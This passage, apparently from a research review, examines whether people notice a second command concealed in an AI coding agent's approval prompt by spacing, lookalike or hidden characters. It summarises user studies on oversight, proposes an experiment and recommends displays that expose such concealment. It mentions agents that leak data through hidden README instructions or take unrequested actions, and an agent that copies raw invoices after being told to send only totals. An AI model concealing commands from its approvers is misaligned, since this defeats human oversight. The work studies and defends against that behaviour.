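Two ratings were strongly related to noticing a problem. Participants who thought the output matched their expectations poorly noticed a problem 24.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for the rest. Those who had little trust in the output noticed one 23.2% of the time, compared with 7.0% for the rest. Li and colleagues call these ratings key predictors, but participants gave them after the task. Someone who had just spotted an error would naturally report less trust, so the ratings may be a result of noticing rather than a cause.

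Attitudes measured before the tasks are better evidence, and most of them made little difference to whether people noticed anything. People with high confidence in their ability to spot AI errors noticed something 8.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for people with lower confidence (p = 0.92). How often people said they check AI output also made no difference.

The evidence on initial trust is mixed. Noticing rates did not differ by initial trust, but the 85 people who noticed a problem had started with slightly less trust than the other 218 (3.68 against 3.96 on a five-point scale). Previous bad experience with AI was related to noticing in both analyses. People who had such experience, or were unsure whether they had, noticed something 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the others.

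Technical professionals showed no advantage in noticing problems. With the passive notice, 6.8% of them noticed something, compared with 9.6% of other participants, and they also did slightly worse with the other two warnings. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the output and take the agent's process for granted. But the gaps are small enough to be chance, so they don't establish that expertise makes people worse at noticing problems. People with a master's degree or a doctorate did notice problems less often than people with less education (4.6% against 10.7%, p = 0.003).

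The researchers also argue that people recognise a risky task but don't act more carefully. Participants rated the medical task as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed something wrong only 7.3% of the time. However, in the sample questionnaire, the severity question begins by revealing the manipulation. If the medical questionnaire did the same, the 4.33 rating measures how serious the problem seemed to people who had just been told about it, and they may not have been thinking about any risk while they worked.

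One participant, a student, said they checked the first few items and trusted the rest once those matched. A user who recognises `ls` and approves the whole line may be doing something similar, but one comment isn't enough to tell how common the habit is.

### Seven actions that nobody requested

In Yan's simulated day of agent actions, the prompts described every action accurately and in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. The experiment therefore tests only whether people refuse actions they didn't request.

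The day consisted of email, a trip to the airport and some travel planning. Yan told participants to make decisions while the assistant acted, as if they were supervising a new assistant, and said there were no right or wrong answers. Before the day began, participants answered eight questions about permissions. Several described an assistant doing something uninvited, such as buying an optional extra, so participants had some warning of what might happen.

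The three groups blocked the following shares of the seven unrequested actions:

| Permission design | People | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% |
| Automatic review, with doubtful actions sent to the user | 44 | 53.9% |
| Rules written by the user | 35 | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, the rules fell short of per-action approval by 20.1 percentage points and of automatic review by 14.5 (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 25.8). Only the 20.1-point difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

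People who were asked to approve every action allowed 94.1% of the required actions and refused about 60% of the unrequested ones, so their answers did distinguish between the two kinds. Few experiments in this field report both rates. The result is encouraging for prompts that describe an action accurately in everyday language, but 39% of the actions in this simulated day were unrequested, far more than a user would expect from a working agent.

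Approval depended heavily on the action. This table shows how often people approved each unrequested action when a prompt asked them about it:

| Action | Every action | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
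| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, probably because it seemed helpful. Excluding that call, the overall approval rates for the three groups are 32%, 40% and 61%. Yan classified an action as excessive if the task didn't require it, whether or not the participant wanted it, so approving one isn't necessarily a mistake.

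Some approvals contradicted what participants had said earlier. In the group with rules, 56 prompts concerned a type of action that the participant had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, or they may not have connected the request with their earlier answer.

The rules let only 15 unrequested actions through automatically, and participants approved the other 133 in a prompt. It isn't clear why they approved so many. The approval rates in the last column of the table leave out people whose rule was "never", who might also have refused the action in a prompt. But the 39.6% includes everything that "never" rules blocked, and it is still the lowest of the three. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test this.

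The experiment also roughly tests whether people do better when dangerous requests make up more of what they see. Unrequested actions made up about 39% of the prompts when people had to approve every action, about 52% with rules, and 70% with automatic review. If the idea were right, the group with automatic review should have blocked the most, but it didn't. However, unrequested actions were common in all three groups, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when they are rare.

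### The uneven recruitment

Yan first assigned participants to the three designs at random, then recruited more people only for the group with rules, to bring its size closer to the others. Of the 35 people in that group, only 16 came from the randomised stage. The added participants could have differed from the rest, so Yan repeated the analysis without them. The shortfall against per-action approval was then 25.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2), so the extra recruitment doesn't seem to have produced the result.

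The randomised stage may have another problem. It ended with 34, 44 and 16 people across the three designs. If each design had been equally likely, chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 500 times. Perhaps more people gave up when they had to write rules. Those who stayed might be more patient or agreeable than average, and the repeated analysis wouldn't correct for that.

Participants in all three groups reported high control over the assistant, and their ratings didn't differ reliably between the designs. Researchers who asked only how much control users felt would have missed a 20-point difference in what the users blocked.

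### Watching an agent use a manipulative website

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people supervising an agent that operates websites. Dark patterns are designs that push visitors into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box or a false claim that time is running out. The researchers built 16 websites with one dark pattern each.

Twenty-two people, who didn't know the study was about manipulation, did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight by watching a recording of it. They could pause the recording or skip the rest of the task to show that they disagreed. Letting it play counted as approval.

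In Tang and colleagues' table, people avoided the manipulation more often with supervision in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two, although the paper reports that supervision made people less likely to fall for it in 14. With supervision, the avoidance rate rose from 33% to 80% for boxes ticked in advance and fell from 40% to 25% for unnecessary registration. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person changes a rate by about nine percentage points.

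Much of the benefit may have come from the agent. Tang and colleagues chose Operator because it had done best in earlier tests, where it avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns without help and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People supervising it on those 11 websites had few errors to catch. The remaining five are closer to an approval prompt, because the person had to make the decision. The average avoidance rate on these five was 54% with supervision and 33% without.

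People also avoided manipulation without recognising it. They often ended a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This counted as avoidance even if they had missed the manipulative design. Participants said they hadn't noticed anything manipulative after 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, but it suggests that the higher avoidance rate didn't come from greater awareness.

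Interviews provide some of the best evidence on users' trust in an agent's account of its work. Participants saw the agent's plan in text next to its actions on the website. Most looked back and forth between the two, but some relied on the plan alone. Eight said they kept switching and often missed an action because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said afterwards that they hadn't seen the other products.

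An approval prompt similarly limits what the user sees, because it shows the action the agent chose but not the alternatives. It also puts a description next to the command, and a user who reads only the description is in a similar position to the participants who read only the plan.

### Falling for the same tricks without an agent

In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 39 human participants used altered versions of real websites themselves rather than supervising an agent. Each played a fictional person whose private details they had been given, and the researchers explicitly told them to avoid privacy violations. They each did six tasks, and every website contained some kind of trap.

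Of the 39 participants, 38 (97.4%) accepted a privacy policy that contained malicious instructions. Most also entered sensitive information that the task didn't require, and the overall success rate for this attack was 89.7%. When a form asked for unnecessary private details, such as a credit score, 74.4% of participants entered them. Misleading links deceived 38.5%.

Chen and colleagues give conflicting figures for two other traps. People left an unwanted subscription switched on in 35.9% of cases according to the text, but in 76.9% according to the table. The figures for persuasion to subscribe are closer, at 66.7% and 69.2%. The first discrepancy matters because Chen and colleagues use the lower figure to argue that people resist preselected options better than agents do. If the higher figure is correct, people did about as badly as the best agent in the study.

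The 97.4% may also overstate how careless people were. To move on to the next task, participants had to upload a file that the website produced when they finished the current one. Refusing the policy and leaving, which would be sensible in ordinary life, would have stopped them from continuing the study. The study also had no harmless policy for comparison, and people accept ordinary policies without reading them too, so the result probably reflects how people treat privacy policies more than how well they judge danger.

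Chen and colleagues conclude that human oversight may not reliably prevent failures, and describe participants as overtrusting agents' output. The experiment can't support the claim about trust. Participants rated their willingness to delegate each task to an agent before and after doing the task themselves, and the ratings didn't change significantly. They never saw an agent handle the task, so they had no particular reason to change their minds.

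### Four different measures of noticing

The percentages from these studies are not comparable because the participants had different instructions and the researchers counted different things:

| Study | What participants knew | How often the problem occurred | What counted as noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | An ordinary task, plus one of three warnings | In every task | Answering "yes" or "unsure" when asked about anything unusual |
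| Yan | Supervise an assistant; no right or wrong answers | 7 of 18 actions | Blocking the action, by refusal or by rule |
| Tang and colleagues | Nothing about manipulation | In every task | Avoiding the manipulation, including by ending the task; awareness measured separately |
| Chen and colleagues | Avoid privacy violations | In every task | Not falling for the trap |

Only Yan mixed harmless actions with problematic ones, so only that experiment provides a false alarm rate. In the other three, a participant who suspected everything would have scored perfectly.

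The measures can also undercount or overcount the people who notice a problem. Asking people what they noticed misses those who felt uneasy but said nothing, and being asked later can make people suspicious of something they accepted at the time. Counting refusals misses people who noticed the problem but didn't mind it. Many participants probably reacted this way to the call to the airport. In the supervision experiment, ending a task out of confusion counts as a success. The privacy study gave participants no practical way to stop.

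None of the four studies resembles normal use of an approval prompt very closely. Problems occurred in at least 39% of the actions or tasks, whereas Anthropic's coding testers saw one dangerous prompt in an entire session.

### What applies to a concealed command

Yan's results bear most directly on the last of the four steps, refusal. Participants approved about 40% of the unrequested actions even when the screen described them accurately. So even if an approval prompt displayed a second command perfectly and the user understood it, she might still let it run because it seemed useful or not worth refusing. The 60% refusal rate can't be used as P(refused, if recognised), because buying insurance is a much milder surprise than sending a password to a stranger, which most people would presumably refuse more often.

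The supervision experiment suggests that users may not look at the relevant content, but it doesn't provide a usable estimate of how often this happens. Its participants concentrated on what the agent had selected and overlooked other things on the same website. A user who reads the agent's description and the beginning of a command could miss the rest in the same way. The 38 people who accepted the malicious privacy policy are weaker evidence, because people expect to skip privacy policies.

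*Are You Sure?* is mainly about trust in an agent's finished work. Its participants approved no commands, and in some tasks they had to look beyond the agent's answer to find the error. The 8.6% therefore shouldn't be read as the share of people who notice a concealed command in an approval prompt. The results for the three warnings are more relevant, since they suggest that a warning about a specific problem works better when people can easily check it.

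None of these four studies directly tested trust in the description by showing people the same command with an accurate description and with a wrong one, then comparing how often they approved it. Yan's descriptions were always accurate, and the other studies varied the website or the agent's work. We therefore don't know how many users would approve `ls; date` because it was labelled "List the files" on the line above, even if both commands were in full view.

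## Testing whether users notice a concealed second command

A search of work published up to November 2026 found no experiment that varied how a second command was concealed in an agent's approval prompts and measured how people responded. Researchers would need such an experiment to find out how often people notice the command. Companies that make agents may have run such tests privately.

### The nearest experiments

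Several studies address part of the question. Rashidi's automated test varied the concealment but had no human participants. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, compared approval displays, but their approvers were simulations or language models. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined whether software asks a person before an agent uses a destructive tool. It checked whether a human decision exists, "not whether users read it".

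*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment with people. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks fine unless the reader knows where the file came from.

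Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, six of them unsafe, using one of four prompts. The refusal rates below follow from the published approval counts:

| Prompt | Refused unsafe requests | Refused harmless requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 36.7 points |
| Adds the exact inputs to the tool | 56.7% | 10.0% | 46.7 points |
| Adds the user's instruction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 55.0 points |
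| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 61.7 points |

People refused unsafe requests more often when they had more information, but they also refused harmless requests slightly more often. Reorganising the facts may have helped too, but with only 20 people per prompt, the adjusted difference from the full log could easily be due to chance.

The shorter prompts in this experiment left out the relevant facts, and no prompt used characters or spacing to conceal anything. A third of the unsafe requests were recognisable from the proposed action alone. The results therefore can't show how often users detect a concealed command, but they do show why researchers should report both refusal rates.

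Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes a smaller test in which 15 people each reviewed three README files for anything unusual. None identified the malicious instructions, and in 40% of the reviews, participants commented only on grammar or wording. But the instructions resembled normal setup steps, so the test mainly measured whether people recognized them as malicious. The participants were also reviewing documents rather than approving commands.

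### Participants and the main task

For a direct test, researchers should recruit people who already use coding agents, because a newcomer may not know what a semicolon does. They should record each person's shell experience before looking at the results, so that they can report results for experts and beginners separately.

Participants need a real task, such as repairing a small program until its tests pass. Any bonus should depend on the repair, since paying for refusals would encourage participants to search for bad commands. A script should present the approval prompts so that everyone sees the same ones in the same order. If a participant refuses one, the script can continue with a harmless alternative.

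*Are You Sure?* is a useful model for this test. Li and colleagues gave each participant a fresh, isolated session, and the tutorial encouraged people to concentrate on the task. Their software logged interface actions with timestamps. The study had no task in which the agent behaved properly.

Approving the prompt must not run anything dangerous. Anthropic's experiment changed only the prompt's text, and that method would work here too. The researchers can display the target prompt and have the software ignore the command shown in it, whatever the participant answers.

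### Six versions of one prompt

Researchers should randomly assign each participant to one version of the target prompt. Comparing every concealed version with a prompt that has no second command isn't enough, because spacing can hide a whole command, while lookalike and hidden characters usually only disguise a name in one.

| Group | Second command | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Single command | None | – |
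| 2. Routine pair | A harmless command that fits the task | – |
| 3. Visible | A clearly dangerous command, in plain view | Group 1 |
| 4. Spacing | The same dangerous command, separated by blank space or outside the visible area | Groups 1 and 3 |
| 5. Lookalike | The routine command with a lookalike character in a name | Group 2 |
| 6. Hidden character | The routine command with a hidden character in a name | Group 2 |

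Group 2 is easy to forget, but the study needs it because some people may refuse any prompt with two commands. Without this group, the researchers would count those refusals as successful detection of a lookalike.

Group 3 shows how often people refuse a second command that is fully visible. Even a visible command can be difficult to catch. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* cites a user report to illustrate that complex one-line commands can be hard to interpret. If almost nobody in group 3 refuses, a low refusal rate in group 4 is weak evidence about the effect of concealment.

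Before recruiting participants, the researchers should compare screenshots of each concealed version and its control. If the two look identical, they can leave that version out because participants would have no difference to notice.

### Keeping the target rare and the purpose private

Each participant should see one target prompt among many harmless ones. This makes the target rare, as it would be in ordinary use, and simplifies the statistics because each person contributes one yes-or-no result.

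The target's position should also be assigned at random in advance. Half the participants could see it after 10 harmless prompts and half after 60. The two groups would then start out comparable, which may not have been true of the early and late groups in Anthropic's experiment. The researchers should also report how many people dropped out of each group, since impatient people may leave before the sixtieth prompt.

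The invitation can truthfully describe a study of how developers work with coding agents. The researchers shouldn't mention approval or security, or give questionnaires about risk, until the task is over. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) cites earlier research showing that asking about privacy at the start of a study can make people more cautious throughout. Yan's opening questions about permissions may have had a similar effect.

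### What to record

The refusal is the main outcome, but the other measurements help explain it:

- **Stated reason.** After every refusal, including refusals of harmless requests, the software asks for a short explanation. If it asked only after the target, the question itself would reveal that something was wrong.
- **Time.** The software records how long the prompt was open. In Yan's experiment, people who had to allow or deny every action spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision. The median in the study by Hossain and colleagues ranged from 16 seconds with the shortest prompt to 39 with the full log. Times vary so much between designs that it makes more sense to compare the target with the same person's earlier prompts.
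- **Scrolling and expansion.** These records show whether the hidden part ever reached the screen. The software should also save an image of the target prompt as each participant saw it.
- **Gaze.** An eye tracker can show whether somebody looked at the second command, though she may have looked without understanding it.
- **Recall.** The session ends right after the target, while the person still remembers it.

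The recall questions should go from open to specific. Researchers should first ask an open question, such as whether anything about the agent's requests seemed unusual. They can then ask how many commands the last prompt contained. They should wait until after these questions to show two images, one with the second command and one without, and ask which the participant saw.

Half the people who guess will pick the right image. If everyone else remembers correctly, the share who remember is twice the share of correct answers minus one. For example, if 60% of answers are correct, 20% of people remember.

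A final step can separate people who didn't look from people who wouldn't have understood. The researchers show the target prompt again, say that something in it is wrong, and ask what it is. A developer who then finds the second command had the knowledge to recognise it. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment of this kind on code review, in which many developers who had missed a vulnerability found it once they knew it was there.

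### Why refusals overstate noticing

Suppose 10% of people refuse the harmless control and 13% refuse the version with a concealed command. Users would have stopped 13% of the concealed commands, but it would be wrong to say that 13% of users noticed them, because about 10% would have refused anyway.

The correction applied earlier to altered domain names works here too, with the harmless control as the baseline. If F is the refusal rate for the control and R the rate for the concealed version, the share who noticed, N, is:

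N = (R − F) / (1 − F) = (0.13 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.033

So only about 3% noticed.

The three-point difference is the reliable part of this result because people were randomly assigned to the two versions. Converting it into a noticing rate assumes that everyone who notices the command refuses it. That may overstate how often people refuse, since the people in Yan's experiment who had to decide on every action approved about 40% of the unrequested ones. If only 60% of those who notice the command refuse it, the formula becomes (R − F) / (0.60 − F), and the estimated noticing rate rises to 6%. The recall questions can identify people who saw the command and still let it run.

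Participants' stated reasons provide a second check. Two raters who don't know which version each participant saw can sort the explanations by whether they mention the second command or altered name. If 13 of 100 participants refuse and only two mention either one, two is a sensible minimum for the number who noticed, because some of the other 11 may have sensed a problem they couldn't describe.

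The same correction would lower Anthropic's figure of 13.6%. If its testers would have refused harmless prompts at the 3% rate seen in ordinary use, about 10.9% noticed the danger and refused because of it. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier report that Claude Code users approve 93% of prompts, which implies a rejection rate of 7% and lowers the estimate to 7.1%. Neither rejection rate was measured in the testers, so these figures only illustrate how much the estimate depends on the missing control.

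### How many people the test needs

In Anthropic's test, 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 11.6% to 15.8%. The interval accounts for chance variation but not for differences between the testers and ordinary users.

To plan a new test, the researchers have to choose the smallest difference they want to be able to detect. A common standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. For two groups of equal size and the usual 5% significance threshold, a good approximation is:

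people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The number rises quickly as the difference shrinks:

| Refusal rates to tell apart | People per group |
|---|---|
| 13.6% and 25% | about 185 |
| 13.6% and 5% | about 175 |
| 3% and 6% | about 750 |
| 10% and 13% | about 1,770 |

Six groups of 185 would require 1,110 people, roughly the size of Anthropic's study. Groups of that size would be large enough to detect whether a redesigned prompt raises refusals of a visible command from 13.6% to 25%, but far too small to distinguish the 10% and 13% in the earlier example. The 95% interval for that three-point difference would run from about −3.5 to 9.5 points, so the researchers couldn't tell whether anybody had noticed the concealed command.

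The last two rows have the same three-point difference, but the test is less than half the size when fewer people refuse the harmless control prompts. A pilot is therefore worth running to find out why people refuse them. If the first command looks strange, the researchers should change it.

The pilot should also measure how often people refuse the visible version. If 13.6% refuse it and 10% refuse the control, concealment can lower refusals by at most 3.6 points, and even detecting the difference between the visible version and the control would take about 1,260 people per group. A more obviously dangerous command would make the effect of concealment easier to measure.

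Each extra comparison also adds a chance of a false positive. If the researchers divide the 5% threshold equally among four comparisons, they need about 260 people per group instead of 185. Before collecting data, they should publish which comparison is the main one and the rules for excluding participants, as Yan did.

It is tempting to save money by showing each person several dangerous prompts. Apart from making the target less rare, this yields less information than it seems to, because a cautious person tends to refuse all of them. If m is the number of dangerous prompts per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers, the effective number of decisions is:

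total decisions / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

The 20 people in each group of the Hossain study made a total of 120 decisions about unsafe requests. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 between decisions by the same person, these provide about as much information as 48 independent decisions. Hossain and colleagues allowed for this correlation, which is partly why their intervals are wide.

### What a zero means

A concealed version may produce no detections. Suppose the researchers count a detection only if a participant refuses and mentions the second command, and none of 300 participants does. The true detection rate could still be close to 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, the chance of no detections would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

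The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of people. For the 15 people who reviewed README files, a more exact calculation gives about 18%. That result is consistent with nobody noticing such instructions, but also with one in six people noticing them.

*DelegationBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models ask before acting, is a good example of how to report a result of zero. No model took an action the user had refused in 268 valid episodes, and the paper also reports an upper limit of 1.41% on the rate, calculated with the Wilson method. For a single family of models, with about 54 episodes, the limit rises to 6.64%. For zero out of 300, the same method gives 1.3%, slightly more than the simple rule.

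### The four steps in numbers

All values in this example are assumed. A thousand people receive a prompt in which blank space separates two commands, so the second is visible in larger windows but not in smaller ones.

| Step | Assumed probability | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Display: the command is inside the window | 0.60 | 600 |
| Looking: the person's eyes reach it | 0.50 | 300 |
| Recognition: she understands that it doesn't belong | 0.40 | 120 |
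| Refusal: she says no because of it | 0.90 | 108 |

The product is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.108, so 108 people stop the command because of what it is. Some of the other 892 will refuse for another reason. If 5% of them do, that adds about 45 refusals and brings the total to 153.

A study that recorded only approvals and refusals would report a refusal rate of 15.3%. Correcting for the 5% false alarm rate gives (0.153 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 10.8%, which matches the 108 people who recognised the command and refused. But 120 people recognised the command, and the researchers would need the recall questions to identify the 12 who approved anyway.

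The assumed 0.50 probability of looking is the least certain value. In Salerno's survey, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 agent users said so (19%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 43%), and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. Replacing 0.50 with 0.19 lowers the final product from 10.8% to about 4%.

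Both figures are self-reported, and careful reading isn't quite the same as looking at a particular command, but they are still a reason to measure this step directly. Saved images can establish the first probability, gaze data the second, and recall the third. The stated reasons help with the fourth.

### How such a test can mislead

The most serious problem is that warning participants could make them more likely to notice the second command than they normally would be. Braz and colleagues randomly assigned 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review code with or without an instruction to focus on security. Those who received the instruction were eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability, according to the paper. Adding a security checklist to the instruction didn't significantly improve detection.

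Reviewing code takes longer than answering a prompt, so the factor of eight may not apply to prompts. But even a much smaller effect would obscure the differences this test is meant to measure. At the end, the researchers should ask participants what they thought the study was about, so that they can report the results with and without those who guessed correctly.

Targets that appear too often cause a similar distortion. Half the requests in the Hossain study were unsafe, and Hossain and colleagues call for future studies to vary this share. The main test should keep its single target, but a separate group could see, say, one dangerous prompt in five. Comparing the two groups would show how much the detection rate depends on how often targets appear. This would help in judging older experiments that used frequent targets.

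A result from one font or window size may not hold for others. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), a study of invisible marks in text in 40 languages, notes that what a reader can see depends on the installed fonts. Some substitute characters look identical to the original, while others are often wider or styled differently. Li and colleagues gave the same warning about hidden characters in their study of document marking.

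It is better for researchers to let participants use their own terminals and to record each terminal's font and window size. Giving everyone the same setup would reduce random variation, but the results would cover only one display. If the budget allows, they could repeat the spacing version in a small window and the lookalike version in a second font.

The test software can also remove the hidden characters. In *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, a simulated copy and paste removed all the inserted hidden characters in every language. If a survey tool does the same, participants in the hidden-character group will see the same prompt as the control group, and the researchers will wrongly conclude that nobody can detect hidden characters. They should save the exact text that reached each participant and compare it with the intended text.

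People in a study may have less to lose than developers working on their own machines, as in Anthropic's experiment. Participants might care more about the project if they work on it for half an hour before the target appears. The recall questions should also cover whether participants who approved the target would have done so on their own computer, although their answers will be less reliable than their behaviour.

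### The ethics of withholding the purpose

If participants know the study is about concealed commands, it no longer measures what they would notice in ordinary work. The researchers therefore have to withhold this, but they don't have to lie about the risks. The consent form can state that the study will reveal its full purpose at the end, that the agent has no access to personal files, and that participants can stop at any time without losing their payment. This information may make participants less careful with the commands, but they have a right to know it.

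Braz and colleagues told participants that they wanted to improve code review in general, and disclosed the vulnerabilities after the review. The same approach would suit this test. During the debriefing, participants should see the target prompt with the second command marked, learn that no command ran, and have a chance to withdraw their data now that they know what it is for.

Participants who approve a dangerous command may feel foolish or worry about their jobs, particularly if their employer recruited them, so employers should receive only group results. When debriefing participants who saw a concealed version, researchers should tell them clearly if the display left little or nothing to notice.

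An ethics board should review the plan first. *Are You Sure?* had ethics board approval. Yan had no access to a board, so that study received no formal review, although participants consented and the simulation touched no real accounts. A company testing its own product may also lack an outside board, and it faces the temptation to try the target prompt on ordinary customers. Customers would have a real stake in the outcome, but they wouldn't have agreed to take part, and any who later learned of the test might stop trusting genuine prompts. Anthropic avoided this problem by hiring testers for its experiment.

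The published article can leave out the exact strings, describing each version by its class and showing screenshots of harmless equivalents. Other researchers must still be able to repeat the test, so the strings can go to those who ask for them, as well as to the software's developer.

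## Showing commands so that concealed content becomes visible

Developers of approval prompts can keep users from missing many concealed commands by using a faithful display, which shows everything that will be executed in a form a person can see. The Unicode Consortium has published two standards on related problems. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024), known as UTS 55, covers the display of program code, and *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), known as UTS 39, explains how software can detect lookalike and hidden characters. Neither was written for approval prompts, so some of the advice needs adapting.

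### From the tool call to the screen

A developer could build a faithful display in seven steps:

1. Take the exact text that the harness will pass to the shell, and use that one copy for everything that follows.
2. Split the text into commands, put each on its own line and state how many there are.
3. Put a visible label wherever there is a hidden character.
4. Mark words that mix alphabets in a misleading way or look like a different, known name.
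5. If something doesn't fit, state how much is missing.
6. Show the agent's description separately, and say that the agent wrote it.
7. After approval, run the command only if the text is still the text that was on the screen.

For the line `ls; date`, the result might look like this:

```
The agent wants to run 2 commands (all 8 characters shown)

  1   ls
  2   date

The agent's own description, not checked: "List the files"
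```

If the prompt splits a line at the semicolon and shows the two commands separately, users don't need to know what a semicolon does and can't mistake the second command for an option of the first. They can also see that the description covers only one of the commands. Claude Code already splits lines this way to apply its permission rules, so showing the result should take little extra work.

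### Splitting the line correctly

The software can't simply cut the text at every semicolon, as these harmless lines show:

| Line | Commands to list |
|---|---|
| `ls; date` | Two |
| `echo "ls; date"` | One, because the quotation marks turn the rest into text to print |
| `echo "$(date)"` | Two, because the shell runs `date` first and `echo` prints its result |

The third line is the easiest to miss because one command is inside another. The prompt could list `date` on an indented line below `echo`. If the software can't work out the structure, it should show no count rather than guess, because a user who reads "1 command" will stop looking for a second.

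The prompt must also start a new line only where the shell does. In one of the Unicode Consortium's examples, an editor shows a comment with a safety check on the line below it. The character between them is a line separator that the C language doesn't recognise, so the compiler treats both lines as one comment and the check never runs. In a draft addition to an international standard on programming language vulnerabilities, ISO/IEC JTC1/SC22/WG23 (2024) advises language designers to diagnose line endings that don't match the system's conventions. An approval prompt can similarly label every line-break character that the shell would not treat as the end of a line.

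### Labelling hidden characters

If `date` contains a zero width space, the prompt could show `da[zero width space]te`. To decide which characters to label, the software could start with Unicode's Default_Ignorable_Code_Point property, which marks characters that normally have no visible glyph. This property leaves out control characters such as the backspace. The Unicode Consortium also names some obscure formatting characters, including a set for Egyptian hieroglyphs, that need a visible glyph because the text is too easy to misread without one. Unusual kinds of space should also be labeled.

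Listing the characters that may appear without a label is safer than listing those that need one, because a prompt with an outdated list of hidden characters would leave new ones unlabelled. Unicode 18.0 adds 13,047 characters, according to the Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*.

The agent could also write the words "[zero width space]" in a command as ordinary text, so the prompt has to show its labels in a style that the command can't imitate, such as reversed colours. In a terminal, a command can contain characters that change colours, so the prompt has to replace those with labels too.

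Replacing a hidden character with a label can create a new error. In the Consortium's example, two invisible characters keep the words in the right order in a line of mixed Arabic and English that reads "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google". If an editor shows labels for these characters but doesn't apply their effect, the line appears to say that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube. The Consortium therefore recommends adding the labels while keeping the characters' effect.

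In a shell command, preserving the effect of a direction control could let the control rearrange nearby words. UTS 55 prevents this by dividing a line into units, such as names or quoted strings, and keeping the units in a fixed order. Right-to-left text runs in its natural direction inside its unit but can't move the units around it. Forcing every character into left-to-right order would be simpler, but it makes Arabic illegible or changes its meaning. For example, one string in the standard would look like "welcome" when the program prints "forbidden father".

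A browser prompt can set the direction of each unit separately. Terminals often can't, and for such programs the Consortium suggests inserting direction marks into the code itself. This is unsuitable for a command awaiting approval because it changes the text that will run. A terminal prompt could instead put each word of an affected command on its own line, since reordering stops at the end of a line.

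### Shortening, describing and approving

An unmarked cut can hide more text than users expect. The test command that prints the numbers from 1 to 2,000 is 8,897 characters long. If the prompt has room for only 80, it should state that 8,817 characters are missing, not just add an ellipsis. Better still, it should shorten only the inputs to commands and always list every command's name, so that users who don't expand the text still know how many programs will run. The prompt should also replace long runs of blank space with a label such as "[300 spaces]", which takes up less room and keeps the spaces from pushing other text out of view.

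The description needs its own place and label because the model writes it and may be wrong. Putting it below the commands, as in the example above, lets users read the commands before the agent's account of them. This order is untested, and some users may find a command harder to understand without an introduction.

The software can compute a hash of the command, a short code that changes if the text changes, when it displays the prompt and again just before running the command. If the two hashes differ, it asks the user again. It should also ignore keys pressed before the prompt appeared, since a user who is typing when it appears may approve it by accident.

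The same command can have different effects depending on where it runs. `ls` lists whichever folder the shell is in, so the prompt should name the folder, and a change of folder should require new approval. If a command runs a script, the approval should also apply only to the script's contents as they were when the prompt appeared, because the agent could edit the file before running it.

### Finding lookalikes with skeletons

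Software can't decide by looking whether two words look the same, so it converts each word to a "skeleton" and compares the results. The skeleton is a string in which a single standard character, called the prototype, replaces all the characters that look alike. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2021) defined the procedure as three operations:

1. Normalise the text, so that characters with several possible codings all use the same one. The letter "é", for example, becomes an "e" followed by a separate accent.
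2. Replace each character with its prototype from the Consortium's data file.
3. Normalise again, because the replacements may have undone the first step.

Two strings X and Y are confusable if skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y). The current version, in the Unicode Consortium's UTS 39, adds two operations. It starts by putting the characters in the order they would appear on screen, to account for right-to-left text, and it removes hidden characters after the first normalisation.

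Suppose that a project contains a folder named "café", and a command names a folder that looks the same but contains a Cyrillic "с" and a zero width space:

| Operation | Name in the command | Name of the real folder |
|---|---|---|
| Stored text | Cyrillic с, a, f, zero width space, é | c, a, f, é |
| Put in display order | No change | No change |
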